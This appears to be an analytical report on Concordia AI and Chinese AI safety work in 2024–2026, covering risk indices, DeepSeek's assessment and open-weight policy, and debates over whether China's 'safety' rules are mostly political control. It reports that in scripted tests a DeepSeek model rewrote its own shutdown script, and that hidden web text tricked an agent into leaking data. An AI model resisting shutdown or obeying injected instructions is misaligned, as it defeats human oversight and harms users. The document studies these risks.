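Concordia AI reported on 29 May that the trends had diverged by the first quarter of 2026, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety on loss-of-control risks stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model directly to refuse questions about weapons, but it is much less clear what training would keep an agent from escaping its operator's control.

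Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the Risk Monitor at WAIC on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". By comparison, the largest rise in the first edition was 50% over a year. The new rise also came less than three months after Concordia AI had reported better misuse safeguards. New models may account for some of it, but it coincided with a new version of the platform, and any change in the tests or the formula would move the indices even if the models stayed the same. Scoring the same older models under both versions would separate the two effects. Without that comparison, "severalfold" can't be taken to mean that AI became several times more dangerous over the summer, and the rise can't be added to the 2025 percentages.

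### One model, with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's November 2026 test of a DeepSeek model shows how much a result can depend on the provider's guardrails. DeepSeek had released the model, V4 Pro 0813, with open weights in August. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Concordia AI tested it in the Risk Monitor's four original domains and in harmful manipulation. In some of the loss-of-control tests, the model could alter the script meant to shut it down. It did so in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

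The 12% figure is closer to what a customer of DeepSeek's hosted service would face. The 40% figure applies to someone who downloads the weights, because the provider's filters stay on its servers. The researchers stressed that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, so neither figure estimates how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The 40% figure could also be higher if an attacker retrained the model, which Concordia AI did not test because it examined only the model's inputs and outputs.

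DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). In the report, Concordia AI says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and that the two agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. The unflattering headline result is some evidence that these terms kept the assessment independent. Still, Concordia AI now scores DeepSeek's models on a public platform while also taking its money for assessments, and the terms of one contract can't remove that conflict of interest.

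### The 2026 State report

The fourth State report came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website. The report continues the count of Chinese safety papers that Concordia AI began in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the count reached 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

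In May 2024 Concordia AI reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month, so output seems to have almost quadrupled in two years. The comparison is rough because the older figure is a six-month average and the newer one covers a single month, which a conference deadline could easily inflate. Some of the growth may also come from researchers switching to frontier models, the only kind the 2024 rules counted. The rise from 36 to 57 is a better guide to the recent trend because both figures come from the same report, although each also covers a single month.

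The number of key groups has grown more slowly, from 24 in December 2024 to 28. If a group still needs three papers in a year to count as key, much of the extra output probably comes from groups that were already active or from authors who publish on safety only occasionally.

Money may be one reason. In an October essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers in China have little philanthropic funding and few full-time jobs. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and commercial safety providers need customers willing to pay. Corvino thinks this favours established institutions, which fits the large share of universities among the key groups. The available donation figures don't separate out AI safety, so they don't show how little money there is.

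*AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that the government's arms control white paper that year warned about AI combined with dual-use chemicals but did not address biological, nuclear or cyber misuse. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could lead to loss of control, which it considered unlikely in the near term and therefore ranked as a medium-to-low priority. It was more worried about present models, and when it tested coding models, it found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

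Agents got attention faster. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency response team warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the team's concerns included malicious plugins, misread instructions and web pages with hidden text that tricks the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. Chinese officials can evidently move quickly when a product is already popular and the harm is easy to picture, but neither was true of loss of control in the stronger sense.

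### From August to December 2026

On 10 September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Later that month, Concordia AI analysed version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework from the standards committee TC260. The committee had named long-term risks in 2024 but had not set tests for them.

Beijing was much less willing to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need Chinese cooperation, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) called China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. At their September summit, neither Xi nor President Trump agreed to slow anything down, but SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a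 dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents.

The harder domestic question is what to do about open weights. At WAIC in July, Xi called for encouraging open source, and his next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI controllable. Some observers took the call for open source as a decision to keep releasing models whatever the risk, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government insists on both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Concordia AI published an analysis of the risks and benefits of open weights on 30 September, and in late October it argued that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

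Companies meanwhile started to set conditions of their own. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for putting a model online and for releasing its weights. It borrows red-line categories from the Framework and sorts models into three tiers in each of four risk domains, as ChinaTechNews reported:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open model in that domain, and DeepSeek can release them under its standard procedures.
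- L2 models match or beat the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse them against the red lines, reduce the risks, test them without guardrails and get its ethics committee's approval.
- L3 models reach the level of the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release the weights only if its analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

The policy addresses the gap between 40% and 12% because DeepSeek will remove its external filters and retest a model before releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend a stronger test, in which the developer also tries to train away the model's own refusals.

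Another weakness of the tiers is that they compare a model with what is already available. If any company releases a dangerous open model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model becomes L1 and faces only the standard procedures. DeepSeek could correct for this by setting fixed limits on model capabilities, but for now it relies on expert judgement and has not committed to publishing its full safety analyses for the top tier.

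## How the reports were received and used in China and abroad

In December 2026, DeepSeek took red-line categories from the Framework for its own policy. Outsiders can rarely see a company use a Concordia AI publication in this way. Most of the evidence for the organisation's influence concerns who read its work or came to its events, and much of it comes from Concordia AI itself.

### Concordia AI's own account

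In its May 2024 survey, Concordia AI said that Tse had shared its first survey with other attendees at the Bletchley summit. Staff had also briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of leading Western developers) and two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Concordia AI also reported coverage in Politico and Sixth Tone, and more than 700 newsletter subscribers at AI labs, governments, think tanks and news outlets.

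These figures measure activity. A briefing shows that someone at Google DeepMind wanted to hear about Chinese safety work, but Concordia AI reported no change in what DeepMind or the think tanks did afterward. Concordia AI is also the only source for the list of briefings, though it would have been risky to invent meetings that the other participants could deny.

Sixth Tone cited the first survey as evidence that Chinese interest in AI safety had clearly risen over the previous year. Concordia AI said that Jeffrey Ding had recommended the survey in *ChinAI*, a newsletter on Chinese AI. In May 2024, the newsletter linked to the launch event for the second edition.

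The first survey is unlikely to have helped get China into the Bletchley summit, because the hosts must have settled most of the guest list before it came out. Concordia AI's public arguments over the summer may have had some influence, but so may many other people's. The British organisers did take Concordia AI seriously, and it was one of several Chinese non-governmental institutions that attended.

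### Readers abroad

Some early readers were already worried about AI catastrophe. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed the survey's findings about the algorithm registry and ethics review. Policy researchers were also studying the subject independently. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published a history of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It traced the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who were concerned about AI in the late 2010s, and to prominent Chinese figures' later role in international meetings and statements. By this account, the movement described in Concordia AI's surveys had begun years earlier.

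Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, covered the laboratory's 2025 tests under the Framework in *Import AI 422*. Clark (2025) used the headline "China cares about the same safety risks as us" and wrote that the results resembled those of Western labs. He described the study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, as the work of Shanghai AI Laboratory, although it also drew on the Framework that Concordia AI had co-written.

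One laboratory does not represent all of China, even if the government backs it. Chinese researchers also read Western safety work closely, which partly explains the resemblance. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz attended the launch of a safety hub at Tsinghua University in July 2026 and saw research that displayed the logos of Apollo Research, METR and other Western groups as prior work. If a Chinese team borrows its list of dangers from abroad, its choice of what to test does not independently confirm that the list is right. Its test results can still be informative, and a state-backed laboratory evidently took the dangers seriously enough to write a hundred pages about them.

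### The argument over American policy

In a 2025 op-ed for Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse argued that Chinese leaders see safety as a precondition for moving fast. At Davos that January, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Tse was responding to a common argument in Washington that China doesn't care about AI safety, so any American regulation risks handing Beijing the lead.

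The rest of the reply was a list of things China had done:

- The national emergency response plan put AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators required safety assessments before the release of generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market.
- China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.
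- Chinese output of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year.

This is good evidence that China regulates AI, but weaker evidence that it regulates the dangers Concordia AI writes about. A product can break Chinese rules by being unregistered or producing banned political content, so the 3,500 removals could have little to do with weapons or loss of control. A count of standards likewise doesn't show how many address those dangers. The papers are more relevant, but they reflect what researchers care about, not what the government enforces.

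The op-ed matters most to readers who accept that advanced AI is dangerous but fear that the United States would be slowing down alone. Tse also complained that the US and Chinese governments had not met to discuss AI risks since May 2024. They launched a new dialogue in May 2026, as Concordia AI reported, but many people had asked for one and there is no sign that the op-ed contributed.

Tse made a similar case that October on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The episode, *Chinese AI*, covered possible routes to cooperation, such as shared red lines and emergency protocols. Labenz, the host, visited China the following summer and afterward presented a more detailed version of the argument, based partly on the Risk Monitor.

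Labenz conceded that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. But in Labenz's view, OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead, and the remaining American companies look much like the Chinese ones. Labenz based this view on Concordia AI's plot of 47 models by capability and safety, and on FAR.AI's work on how easily attackers can get around safeguards.

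The comparison is lopsided because Labenz removed the two best American companies but kept the best Chinese ones, which would narrow almost any gap. Some of the gap also remained, since FAR.AI found the Chinese models easiest to break, with Google's and xAI's models between them and the two leaders. It is more defensible to say that a national average hides how much American companies differ, so an American company can't claim to be safe just because it is American.

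Anthropic sponsors the show, and the conclusion is favorable to Anthropic, but listeners can check what Labenz says about the ranking against the scores that Concordia AI publishes.

### Access and adoption in China

Concordia AI has good access to the people who shape Chinese AI policy, partly through its seat on the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance's safety committee. In December 2023 it chaired the frontier safety session at a forum run by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It has held its own forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference every year since 2024. The 2026 speakers included the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the United Nations technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI governance.

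Concordia AI reported that Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua dean and former president of Baidu, proposed at the 2024 forum that 10% of AI research and development be devoted to safety and security. Concordia AI's own survey had listed him among the supporters of a minimum share two months earlier, so his proposal is not evidence that he adopted the host's ideas by taking part in the forum.

The committee seat also had a limited effect, at least at first. In the same survey, Concordia AI wrote that China's influential industry associations, several of which had set up safety projects or committees, were mainly working on content and data security. So the alliance had given Concordia AI a senior advisory role but had not yet made frontier risks its main concern.

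Companies and laboratories provide better evidence of adoption. The clearest cases are Shanghai AI Laboratory, Z.AI and DeepSeek, but all three had worked directly with Concordia AI. DeepSeek published its policy within weeks of the assessment it had paid Concordia AI to carry out, so consulting may have done more than conferences to get the Framework used.

An effect on government is harder to show. TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration have both named risks that Concordia AI writes about, but officials have other sources. In late 2023 the computer scientist Gao Wen, who had briefed President Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, warned in newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department that AGI could lead to human extinction. Officials are much more likely to read those newspapers than an English-language survey. The Sixth Tone article is also little evidence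 of how Chinese readers received the reports, since the site publishes in English.

Readers who follow Chinese AI mainly through Concordia AI may also overestimate how prominent safety is, because its newsletters on WAIC are meant to select the safety news. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* covered safety as one topic among several, and its key takeaways began with the shortage of computing power and Chinese anger at American export controls.

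Concordia AI's staff also help write international documents. Ng, Concordia AI's senior programme manager in 2024, joined the writing team for Bengio's International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*. Tse sits on the steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose principles for AI systems include human oversight and the ability to interrupt them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists Concordia AI as an affiliation, alongside Oxford, MIT and Stanford.

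These roles show that specialists abroad trust the organisation's expertise, but they are poor evidence of independent support for its ideas because few people are involved. Bengio, Xue and Zhang have all spoken at Concordia AI's forums and sit on the Singapore committee with Tse. Participants in such groups may also not fully agree with what is published. When Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop on safety testing in December 2024, they warned that participants did not necessarily endorse everything in the published summary.

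### Safety and political control

Critics of the view that China takes AI safety seriously begin with the meaning of the word "safety". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, responded to Clark and two Carnegie researchers in a 2025 article. The article does not mention Concordia AI, but its argument applies equally to Tse's op-ed.

The article concerns the standards for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" head the list of risks the questions must cover. Sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the December 2024 safety commitments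 contributed to the standards, so the China Media Project thinks the commitments probably use "safety" in the same sense, with political security first.

It also tested three chatbots by asking them, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also promoted government initiatives.

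Concordia AI had reported the political items on the list of risks in 2023, but it thought officials could extend the testing system to severe risks. Both readings can be true, since a chatbot that won't discuss Uyghur culture may or may not explain how to grow a pathogen. Three chatbots' answers to a political question don't show whether it would.

The criticism does weaken arguments that count Chinese regulation as safety regulation regardless of what it tests for. Tse's figures for standards and removed products are open to this criticism. The count of research papers is less vulnerable because Concordia AI selects papers by subject, but those papers can also involve judgments about values. Concordia AI's 2024 survey included FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark that tests models for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Harmony is a traditional ideal, and a test for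 it need not be political, but a model could also score well by avoiding political disagreement.

The China Media Project adds that AI which helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion is itself a catastrophic risk. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, argues that the information controls in Chinese models spread as people abroad adopt them. Wang also objects that Beijing's plans for global AI governance favour state control and give little attention to non-governmental actors. Wang is criticising Chinese policy in general, not Concordia AI. But the objection is a problem for a non-governmental organisation that wants more cooperation with Beijing, since cooperation on Beijing's terms could leave groups like it with little say.

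Labenz thinks "loss of control" refers partly, but not only, to the party losing control of society. In his July 2026 speech at WAIC, Xi called for emergency-response systems to keep AI under human control. He also spoke about how humans should coexist with machines that think, which fear of dissent alone doesn't explain.

Even sincere concern may not lead to enforcement. China has shown that it can hold companies back. In 2023, according to Cognitive Revolution, developers with chatbots ready had to wait about six months while officials wrote the rules. But those rules mostly dealt with content. Labenz guesses that Chinese companies have not honoured the Seoul commitments because both they and the government consider it the government's job to set standards, so a company that published its own might seem to overstep. That would excuse the companies only if the government set tests for severe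 risks instead.

### How freely Concordia AI can write

In a 2024 conflict-of-interest statement, Concordia AI said that no government or political group funded it or was affiliated with it. It said it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but that none of that work was related to the survey. It did not name the companies, give the amounts or say who paid for the survey, so readers could not check whether it was assessing its own clients, as it openly did with DeepSeek two years later.

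Concordia AI's record of criticism is more reassuring. It criticised both DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Laboratory in the same survey. This evidently did not end its relationship with the laboratory, which co-authored the Framework with it a year later. In 2025 it also criticised government enforcement. The Risk Monitor has given Chinese models poor safety scores in Chinese as well as English, without apparent trouble from the authorities, as Labenz points out.

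Money is only one possible source of pressure, because an organisation in Beijing also needs officials to tolerate it and state-backed institutions to work with it. Each of the criticisms described above is that companies or agencies should do more about risks the government has acknowledged. None is about the party's control of information, which the China Media Project treats as a danger.

Concordia AI's surveys may leave out censorship in Chinese models because they deal with frontier risks. They also leave out military AI. The reason could also be caution, which seems to exist elsewhere in the field: a Chinese professor who had published widely on AI safety told Labenz that *AI 2027*, an American scenario about an AI race between the US and China, was "too political" to read. One professor's remark can't establish Concordia AI's reasons.
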